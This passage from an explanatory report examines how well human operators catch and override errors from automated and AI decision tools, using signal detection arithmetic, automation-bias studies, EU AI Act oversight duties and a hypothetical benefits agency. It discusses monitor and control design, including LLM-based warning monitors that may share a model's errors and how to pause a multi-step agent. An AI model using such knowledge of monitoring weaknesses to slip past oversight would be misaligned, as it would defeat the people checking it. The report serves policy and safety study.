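Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two curves, and zero means that the operator cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and a positive value means that she is reluctant to dispute outputs. For the caseworkers, *z*(0.40) is −0.25 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64, which makes *d′* about 1.39 and *c* about 0.95.

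The false-alarm rate matters because a hit rate is easy to inflate. A caseworker who disputed all 2,000 refusals would catch every error but would not help separate the wrong refusals from the correct ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that scoring only hits rewards blanket suspicion.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. To keep the total cost as low as possible, a caseworker should dispute a file when the evidence in it is at least *β* times as likely to come from a wrong refusal as from a right one:

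*β* = (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a needless dispute ÷ cost of a missed error)

The caseworkers' two rates correspond to a threshold, *β*, of about 3.7. With 1,700 right refusals and 300 wrong ones, that threshold is best only if missing a wrong refusal is about 1.5 times as bad as disputing a right one. That ratio seems hard to defend when a missed error leaves a household without money and a needless dispute leads to a second look at a file. If the agency considered a missed error ten times as bad as a needless dispute and caseworkers changed their threshold to match, they should catch about 260 of the 300 wrong refusals without getting any better at spotting errors. The agency would then have to pay for more than 900 second reviews a month instead of 205.

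If the provider improves the tool so that only 60 of the 2,000 recommended refusals are wrong, caseworkers who dispute right and wrong refusals at the same rates as before will catch 24 errors and dispute 97 right refusals. Only 20 per cent of their disputes will be justified. A caseworker who keeps finding that the tool was right has good reason to dispute less often. The formula also implies that she should, because there are now 32 right refusals for every wrong one instead of about six. If she weighs the two mistakes as before, she catches only about 4 of the 60 errors at her best threshold.

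| Situation | Wrong refusals | Caught | Right refusals disputed | Disputes that are justified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original tool | 300 | 120 | 85 | 59% |
| Original tool, missed error counted as ten times as bad | 300 | about 260 | about 660 | 28% |
| Improved tool, same two rates | 60 | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| Improved tool, threshold adjusted to rarer errors | 60 | about 4 | about 4 | 52% |

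Claimants still benefit from the improvement, because even in the last row only 56 wrong refusals get through, compared with 180 originally. But the human check has become nearly worthless, and an agency would be wrong to keep citing it as a safeguard. This is a theoretical prediction, and real caseworkers don't calculate *β*. Their hit rate might hold up if they regularly saw known errors, or fall even faster if they got bored.

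### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what the system does not flag. A much-cited 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

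AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later study in Milan that used a real AI system and altered 30 per cent of its recommendations by one category. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations. When they saw the AI's advice first, they followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36 per cent). When they made their own reading before seeing the advice, they still switched from a correct reading to the wrong recommendation in 34 per cent.

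This result is disappointing for a popular remedy, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, and the Milan researchers themselves recommend an unaided first reading. It may still be worth doing, since a recorded first judgment lets an organisation count how often staff abandon a correct one. But a study of six readers at one hospital cannot establish how well it protects patients.

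Incorrect advice from a language model can similarly impair physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They were randomly assigned to receive either the original advice or advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Physicians offered the original advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the altered advice scored 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

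The 14 points are an average over all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, the loss in the other three averaged about 28 points. The trial compared flawed advice with sound advice, so it can't show whether these physicians would have done better with no AI.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial in 2026, tested a warning on 72 physicians with AI training. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Automatic monitoring of this kind seems a promising way to help operators detect failures. But the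 three models might well share an error with ChatGPT-5.1 and miss it, and a green light would then make the wrong advice more convincing.

Explanations have a mixed record. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression, some with a recommended antidepressant and an explanation. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. The EDPS reports that their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. In Milan, by contrast, heatmaps that marked where the AI had found something suspicious cut the rate of following wrong advice from 36 to 18 per cent.

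One plausible reason for the difference is that a radiologist can check a heatmap by looking at the marked spot, whereas a clinician cannot look inside a patient to see whether a drug will work. *Trusting the Tool* reports as a general finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. But the Milan figure may make heatmaps look more effective than they are. The researchers altered the recommendation, and if the heatmap still reflected the AI's original judgment, the mismatch was a clue that would be absent if the AI had made the mistake itself.

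### When the system flags nothing

Radiologists seem to cope better with a wrong flag from an AI than with a missing one. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme interpret 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with it. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixated on these images slightly less often than they had without AI.

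When the AI wrongly flagged a healthy woman, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent when they read the same cases without AI. Readers look again when the AI marks something, but seem less likely to do so when it marks nothing. The researchers suggest that vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers without adding more prompts, because reading took longer when there were more of them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports reading times of 34 seconds with four or more prompts and 25 seconds with none.

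The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a usable product would be, so these figures are a poor guide to how many cancers a screening service would miss. They are more useful for deciding where an organisation should put its human check. The benefits agency sends caseworkers only the recommended refusals, which are all visible flags, so nobody looks at the claims that the tool fails to pass on.

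### Rejecting good advice and missing a pattern

People also ignore AI when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy on an identification task. Members of the public switched from their own answer to a wrong AI suggestion in 9.0 per cent of cases, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice. A caseworker who often rejected the tool's advice would let fewer wrong refusals through but lose much of the tool's benefit.

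*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The experiment tested whether human oversight stops an AI system from discriminating, which is a question about detecting a pattern.

Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the study design. The researchers had 528 people add up numbers and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They then trained two versions of a model on these results to predict who would perform well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and the "fair" version left both out. Each of the 1,411 professionals then chose whom to hire or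 lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, alone or with one of the two versions. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

The professionals followed the fair version no more than the generic one. Those who chose alone tended to favour women, but the generic version shifted choices against women and against Italians. The researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic version might lead them to discriminate, but the warning alone did not prevent this shift. Each recommendation looked reasonable on its own, and 12 pairs are too few for anyone to notice a bias against Italians in their own choices.

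Even so, Gaudeul and colleagues describe the overall behaviour as algorithm aversion, meaning reluctance to follow AI, rather than automation bias. When two applicants' grades differed by two steps, the professionals still chose the better-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either version. The two findings are compatible because advice that people mostly ignore can still tilt the remaining decisions in one direction.

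In interviews afterwards, participants said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override. The lack of feedback seriously hinders detection, because a caseworker who never learns which of her disputes were justified cannot adjust her threshold for raising them. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, which would begin to address this problem.

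### When people and AI do better together

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes a 2025 study in which 12 radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support than without it, and spent more time looking at the regions that contained real lesions. The Milan readers' accuracy also rose when the AI's recommendations were unaltered, from 86.2 per cent unaided to 90.1 per cent with AI and heatmaps.

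Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how often the AI is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that correct advice raises an operator's accuracy by 4 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. The operator then gains overall if less than about 12 per cent of the advice is wrong. An experiment with errors in a third or half of its cases would find harm, even though the same operator would benefit from a similar tool that was rarely wrong at work. Experimenters have good reason to plant many errors, since they would otherwise need thousands of cases. But their results measure how people respond to wrong outputs, not whether using the AI is a bad idea.

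Access to independent information probably matters too. Allegheny County's hotline workers could compare a faulty risk score with the phone call and the county's records. If the benefits agency shows its caseworkers only the tool's summary, they have nothing to compare it with, and even an excellent caseworker would have a *d′* close to zero for errors in it.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgments from people and AI is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice and letting them decide. At the agency, a caseworker would assess the claim without seeing the tool's recommendation, and a colleague would examine every case where the two disagree. This would take more staff time, but the tool's mistakes would not influence the caseworker's first judgment.

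People who can consult a good system may not use it well. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians scored 76 per cent on diagnostic cases with a language model and 74 per cent without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians evidently didn't use much of the model's correct advice. Current models are much stronger and make fewer errors, so users lose more when they disregard correct advice.

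Laboratory results may also exaggerate how passively people behave at work. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, so there was no sign that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. However, the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial does not show how physicians would have responded to a wrong assessment.

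### Watching for hours

The supervisor of a moving machine may have only seconds to notice an error after hours in which nothing happened, whereas a caseworker can reopen a file. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The EDPS recounts that the safety driver, whose job was to supervise the car, was watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that her distraction kept her from acting in time and that Uber's system did not do enough to ensure that she was supervising the car.

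The safety driver neglected her task, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that organisations install a machine because it does a job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is working. As the machine improves, that person has fewer failures to notice. An impact assessment that lists "a safety driver will monitor the vehicle" as a safeguard should therefore say how long the driver's shifts are, what else the driver has to do, and how anyone would know if the driver stopped watching.

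### Measuring detection before and during use

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, helps EU institutions assess their own oversight. It covers most of the available methods: planted errors, sampled logs, decisions made without the system, reaction times and workload limits. It sets no minimum for the share of errors that operators must catch, so each organisation has to set its own.

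Planted errors give the most direct measurement, because the tester knows the right answer. Before the benefits agency deploys the tool, senior staff could take closed cases, add known mistakes to some of them, and have caseworkers review them at their normal pace. If caseworkers' true detection rate is 40 per cent, the rate measured with 50 planted errors would usually fall between 26 and 54 per cent. To get within about 5 percentage points of the true rate, the agency would need around 370 planted errors. It would also need to include correct refusals to measure false alarms.

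Each caseworker will see only a small number of planted errors. If a caseworker catches none of five, her hit rate is zero and *d′* becomes infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the hits and 1 to the number of planted errors. Her hit rate is then 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 8 per cent.

The share of planted errors should be close to the share of errors staff will see at work. If 3 per cent of refusals are wrong in practice but 15 per cent are wrong in the test, caseworkers will be more suspicious during the test, and the agency will overestimate how many errors they catch. A realistic test with 50 errors would need more than 1,600 correct refusals. The agency should also plant a pattern, such as a batch of refusals with the same misread payslip, and a silent failure, such as claims that vanish from the queue. For these, it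 should measure how long it takes somebody to report the problem.

The EDPS suggests introducing such anomalies regularly once the tool is in use, provided they do not affect individuals or impair the operators' work. The agency would therefore have to withdraw every planted refusal before a letter went out.

Rechecking a sample of logged decisions reveals the errors that nobody thought to plant. The checklist gives 10 per cent as an example sampling rate. The caseworkers confirm 1,795 refusals a month, of which 180 are wrong, so a second reviewer who rechecked 10 per cent of them would expect to find about 18 errors. From that, the agency could estimate that it had missed somewhere between 100 and 260 errors that month. With the improved tool and the same two rates, the sample would contain only three or four errors, and the agency would need a larger sample or several months of data. Under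 the checklist, the sample should also cover different types of outcome. For the agency, these should include approvals and claims with no decision.

The second reviewer needs a reliable standard for what counts as wrong. A payslip shows whether a wage was misread, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that fairness in hiring has no comparable reference, because EU discrimination law depends on context and judicial interpretation. If nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been, it is hard to show that an operator followed the system too readily. An agency whose rules leave room for discretion could have two reviewers judge each case independently and report how often they disagree.

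The checklist also recommends periodically testing operators' decisions without the system. This shows how many mistakes staff would make on their own and can reveal fading skill. A variant records the caseworker's decision before and after she sees the recommendation, so the agency can count how often a wrong recommendation overturns a correct first judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, discusses this measure of automation bias. The agency should examine the final decision as well as what the operator noticed along the way. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, trainees who had categorised a case correctly still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4 per cent of the time.

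Reaction times are easy to collect but also easy to misread. A slow reaction is itself the failure for a safety driver, whereas the warning sign for a caseworker is a very quick confirmation. An average can hide these quick confirmations. If half take ten seconds and half take twenty minutes, the average is about ten minutes, which looks reasonable.

Workload affects whether operators notice failures. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during oversight. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that research on time pressure is inconsistent, so the agency would do better to find its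 own limit. It could repeat the planted-error test at 10, 20 and 40 files a day and see where the hit rate drops.

The frequency of overrides, one of the checklist's suggested indicators, is a poor measure of detection. In a month with 205 disputes, caseworkers could have caught 120 errors or none. An agency could therefore tick the box for having an indicator even if its caseworkers caught only 5 per cent of errors. The error detection rate, which the checklist also suggests, measures detection directly, but it requires one of the tests above. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes the choice as one between checklists that are simple but potentially ineffective and empirical tests that take a lot of resources.

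The agency should therefore set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate before the first test, when nobody yet has a result to defend. If caseworkers fall short, it can give them more time or better access to the files and test again. It should also consider whether the tool is at fault. The EDPS advises against putting a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and a tool that wrongly recommends 15 refusals every working day may well need that much intervention.

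## Whether operators can override or stop the system

A caseworker who spots a wrong refusal helps the claimant only if she can do something about it. Whether she can depends on her authority, the software, and how her manager treats people who disagree with the tool. She will also sometimes overrule the tool when it was right, which can do harm.

### Disregarding, replacing, stopping and undoing

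An operator disregards an output when she decides as if the system had never produced it, and replaces it when she substitutes another. The difference matters if other software reads the output. A caseworker at the benefits agency could write "entitled, payslip misread" in a claimant's file and the refusal letter could still go out, because the letter software reads the tool's recommendation, which she cannot change.

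Stopping the system affects every claim. If an update makes the tool count all wages twice, correcting refusals one at a time won't work, and someone at the agency has to be able to switch the tool off the same day. That person will hesitate if they don't know how staff would process claims without it.

Undoing means reversing the effects of outputs that the agency has already acted on. Switching off the tool does not recall letters that have already been sent. The agency needs a record of which claims the faulty version handled, staff to decide them again, and money to pay arrears. It should start this work without waiting for claimants to complain.

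Gaube and colleagues also count flagging a case and escalating a decision as interventions, and these may be all a junior caseworker can do. An impact assessment that says "staff can override the system" should therefore specify which of these actions are available, who can take each one, and how long it takes.

### What a real override needs

For an override to work, the operator needs authority, working controls, information, time, and assurance that nobody will punish her for using it. Rules that mention an override do not guarantee these conditions.

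In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Operators with the authority to override or stop a system also need controls that work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a control that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option", and gives the example of a stop button that malfunctions. Operators also need to know, before the output takes effect, what the system is doing and what will happen if they intervene.

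Penalties for overriding a system can be informal, which makes them easy to overlook. A caseworker who confirms a wrong refusal can partly blame the tool, but she bears all the blame if she overrides a correct one. The EDPS observes that operators may hesitate to override a system for fear that it will later prove right. Targets can also discourage overrides. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax records against welfare recipients' reported income, staff were supposed to check debt notices before they went out. Many did not, because managers had set targets for the number of notices and gave less weight to their accuracy.

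Sterz and colleagues propose a more general test. They start from the idea that people oversee a system in order to reduce its risks, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

- causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what would reduce it
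- self-control, which is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk and gives other people's interests due weight

On their account, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. They sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

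Causal power includes both authority and controls. Time pressure can damage more than one condition, since an operator with a few seconds may not understand a warning, and one whose override button disappears too quickly loses causal power. A list of permissions would omit self-control, since a supervisor may have all the controls she needs and still be too tired or bored to use them.

Penalties mostly affect operators' intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that operators who must file a report after each override may leave a wrong output alone if they expect trouble justifying the override. But having to answer for a decision can also make people more careful, so the agency shouldn't simply abolish records of overrides. It could ask caseworkers for a short reason whether they confirm or reject a refusal, which would at least make the two choices take similar effort.

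The definition leaves open how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues say they left this vague deliberately because contexts differ, but it limits what an assessor can conclude from the list. A caseworker may have the file, the training and the right to decide, and still be poor at telling wrong refusals from correct ones. An assessor could find this out only by testing her hit and false-alarm rates.

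### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to July 2026, lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
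- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The requirement to halt in a safe state is a sensible addition because an abrupt stop can be dangerous, for example if a car switches off in the fast lane.

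Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is subject to a stricter rule. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it does not cover some of the uses where a false match would do the most harm.

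The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in these provisions, but little about fitting intentions. They also criticise the list in Article 14 for mixing a concrete stop button with vague duties of understanding, and for omitting the system's inputs. That omission would matter at the benefits agency, where a caseworker can understand a recommendation without noticing that it is based on a misread payslip. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or protects an operator who overrides in good faith, although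 "support" could reasonably include both.

These duties, like the Article 27 assessment, will not apply to the benefits agency until December 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*). For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, they will apply from 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*).

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and legal authorisation. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains that official guidelines treat human involvement as meaningful only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. If a caseworker merely applies the tool's recommendations, regulators would still regard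 the agency's decision as automated.

### Job seekers in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could receive. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that the software scored the answers to 24 questions, taking eight from existing records and the rest from a counsellor, who entered them after an interview. People in the third profile were shut out of nearly all the regular programmes. They made up 33 per cent of the unemployed, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, and had no right of appeal against the profile.

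Counsellors could change a profile, which made them the only real safeguard. Although 49.3 per cent of counsellors had done so at least once, and so knew how the control worked, only 0.58 per cent of profiles were changed.

Each change required a written justification. The software warned counsellors that it recorded all changes, and the ministry could inspect them. Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and 69 per cent of the interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. The EDPS adds that training was insufficient, that counsellors found it hard to judge whether a profile was right, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

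The people using the software did not think it was nearly always right, although the 0.58 per cent figure could be read that way. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

The figure also understates the counsellors' influence. They chose how to phrase the questions and which of the set answers to tick, so they could shape a profile before the software calculated it. The list of obstacles to work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" instead. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. An audit of recorded overrides would have found none of this. The counsellors' discretion did not always help the person it affected.

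*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, groups the influences on counsellors' oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. This usefully corrects research that looks only for automation bias, because a Polish counsellor could have recognised that a profile was wrong and rationally decided to leave it unchanged.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the Polish counsellors, who had a working control but good reasons not to use it, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, had strong reasons to intervene. The aircraft's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which followed fixed rules and contained no AI, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It did so wrongly before both crashes.

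Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting the power to the motor that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. But the EDPS reports that limited transparency and inadequate training made them hesitate or struggle to override it in an emergency. They had the authority and a strong motive to stop it, but they lacked information and had very little time to work out what was happening.

The EDPS attributes the crashes partly to overreliance on automation, but that seems wrong because the crews were fighting the system. Boeing relied too much on the pilots, assuming they would quickly recognise a fault in a system they knew little about.

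The second crash also shows that stopping a system may not undo what it has done. The crew cut the power, but the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had moved it, and they could not wind it back by hand at the speed they were flying. Assessors should therefore test an override in conditions like those of a real failure, with alarms sounding and damage already under way.

### An agent that takes many steps

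An AI agent carries out a task in a series of actions, often without a person looking at each one. Gaube and colleagues list agents among the new challenges for oversight. An override designed for single recommendations works poorly for agents, because an agent may act on its own mistake several times before anyone looks.

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its tool with an agent that handles each claim in 20 steps. The agent reads documents, writes to employers, corrects records, issues the decision and tells the claimant's landlord if housing payments will end. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, about 18 per cent of claims will contain at least one wrong step.

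If the agency required a person to approve every step, staff would soon click "approve" by reflex. With 500 claims a day, they would have 10,000 approvals to make. Even at ten seconds each, which is too short to check a payslip, these would take almost 28 hours of staff time a day.

It makes more sense to ask for approval only before steps that are both harmful if wrong and hard to reverse. Refusals are an obvious candidate, and requiring approval only for them would bring the number of approvals back to about 100 a day. But some irreversible steps come early and look harmless. A letter asking an employer to confirm someone's wages also tells the employer that she has claimed benefits, and a later correction can't undo that disclosure. The agency has to go through the system's actions in advance and decide which ones can be undone.

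The caseworker who approves the result should also see the original payslip and a record of the agent's steps. If the agent misread the wage at step three, everything after that may follow correctly from the wrong figure, and her approval will add very little if she sees only the final result.

An agent paused halfway through a claim may have cancelled the old payment without starting the new one, which leaves the claimant worse off than if it had finished or never started. A proper pause would complete the current claim or return it to its earlier state. It would also cancel messages waiting to go out and withdraw the agent's access to other systems. Otherwise, tasks the agent has already handed on will continue after the pause.

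The agency can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If the system holds refusals and landlord notices until the next morning, staff can cancel a bad batch before it goes out. Payments on successful claims should not be delayed, because waiting would hurt claimants and protect almost nobody. Keeping the earlier version of every record is even easier, and lets staff restore the data even when they cannot reverse the consequences of an error.

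### When acting on disputes reduces errors

Even with every condition in place, overriding can make decisions worse. Suppose the agency acts on every dispute, so that a refusal becomes a grant whenever a caseworker objects. Let *w* be the number of wrong refusals that the tool recommends, *r* the number of right ones, and *H* and *F* the caseworkers' hit and false-alarm rates. The number of errors after the overrides is then:

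*w*(1 − *H*) + *rF*

The first term counts the wrong refusals that they miss, and the second counts the wrongful grants that they create. Without overrides there would be *w* errors. Overriding therefore reduces errors only if *rF* is smaller than *wH*, which is the same as:

*H* ÷ *F* > *r* ÷ *w*

The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate must exceed the ratio of right to wrong outputs. Equivalently, more than half of the disputes must be justified.

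The caseworkers' rates of 40 and 5 per cent are good enough for the original tool but not for the improved one.

| | Original tool | Improved tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate | 8 | 8 |
| Right refusals ÷ wrong refusals | 5.7 | 32.3 |
| Errors without overrides | 300 | 60 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 180 | 36 |
| Wrongful grants created | 85 | 97 |
| Errors with overrides | 265 | 133 |

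With the improved tool, the same caseworkers more than double the number of errors.

This calculation treats wrongful refusals and wrongful grants as equally bad, but they probably aren't. With the improved tool, caseworkers' overrides correct 24 wrongful refusals and create 97 wrongful grants, so overriding is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about four times as bad as a wrongful grant. A benefits agency could defend that ratio, since a family wrongly refused may lose its home. But a wrongful grant can also harm the claimant if the agency later demands the money back. The agency should set the ratio before it sees which answer would be cheaper.

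Another option is to send disputes to a second reviewer instead of acting on them automatically. The improved tool produces 121 disputes a month. If the reviewer settles 95 per cent of them correctly, errors fall from 60 to about 42. At 80 per cent, errors stay at about 60, so the agency pays for 121 reviews with no benefit. A second reviewer is worth having only if she is considerably better than the first, perhaps because she has more time or can telephone the claimant.

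### Child welfare and bail

The best recent field evidence that people can improve on an algorithm comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 children reported by phone to a US agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal to foster care, but they were free to ignore it.

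Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among the children whose teams had access to the score. The teams chose better among children with similar scores, without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes mentioned custody, siblings and changes in the family's circumstances more often than before. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the workers from searching through old records, so they could concentrate on what was new in the call.

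Because the tool gave a score and no recommendation, workers came closest to overriding it when they decided not to investigate a child who scored 20, the highest score. When workers did not have the tool, such children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, on an index that Grimon and Mills built from hospital records, compared with about 0.1 when workers had it. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07), but it suggests that workers who could see a top score and declined to investigate usually had a good reason.

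The law did not allow Grimon and Mills to test whether the algorithm would have done even better alone, so they estimated it. They supposed that the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They also assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that any child whom workers had investigated but the algorithm would have passed over would have been no worse off without the visit. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, children still did slightly better when workers used the score. That difference was within the margin of error, however, so the trial's evidence for giving workers the score is much stronger than its evidence for keeping workers involved rather than relying on the score alone.

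The estimates also suggest that following the score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than unaided workers did, without a matching reduction in harm.

These workers had advantages that Polish counsellors lacked. The score used only the family's history, while the teams also had the new allegation, so they knew what they could add. They discussed each case together and had clear authority to decide. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that an extra step, such as the supervisor's approval that Allegheny County required, does not necessarily stop useful overrides. It may well stop them when staff have only four minutes and no new information.

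The evidence from bail decisions is less encouraging, and Grimon and Mills cite two studies as evidence of questionable overrides. Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of lenient bail for moderate-risk defendants who were Black than for similar defendants who were white. Angelova and colleagues (2022) estimated that 90 per cent of the judges in their study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better.

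That spread makes an average a poor basis for policy. Banning overrides would discard the best judges' knowledge, but allowing every override would let the other judges do damage. Finding out what the good judges know would be more useful. Angelova and colleagues' evidence suggests that these judges make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacks, which was also the social workers' advantage.

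### Why the override rate is a poor measure

The share of outputs that operators override is an equally poor guide to how many errors they notice and to quality in general. A low override rate does not prove that the system is good, or a high one that the staff are vigilant.

The benefits agency's caseworkers dispute 205 of 2,000 refusals, about 10 per cent, and reduce the number of errors from 300 to 265. If they picked 205 files at random, they would dispute about 31 wrong refusals and 174 right ones, and the number of errors would rise to about 443. Staff with the same dispute rate can therefore reduce errors or do serious harm by adding many more.

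The rate at which operators override the system is ambiguous. A low rate may mean that the system is rarely wrong, that operators trust it too much, or that they are afraid of the ministry. A high rate may mean that the system is bad, that operators dislike it, or that they have information it lacks.

A change in the override rate can still be worth investigating, as can a difference between offices. If one office overrides 10 per cent of refusals and another with similar claimants overrides none, a manager at the second office may have told staff not to override. To find out whether staff are overriding the right decisions, the agency has to recheck a sample of both changed and confirmed files.

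### Whether human oversight excuses bad systems

Some critics think that the whole approach is misguided. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow agencies to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects the public only if people can reliably recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
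3. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do this.
4. The condition therefore leaves most of the risk in place, while reassuring officials and the public that somebody has dealt with it.
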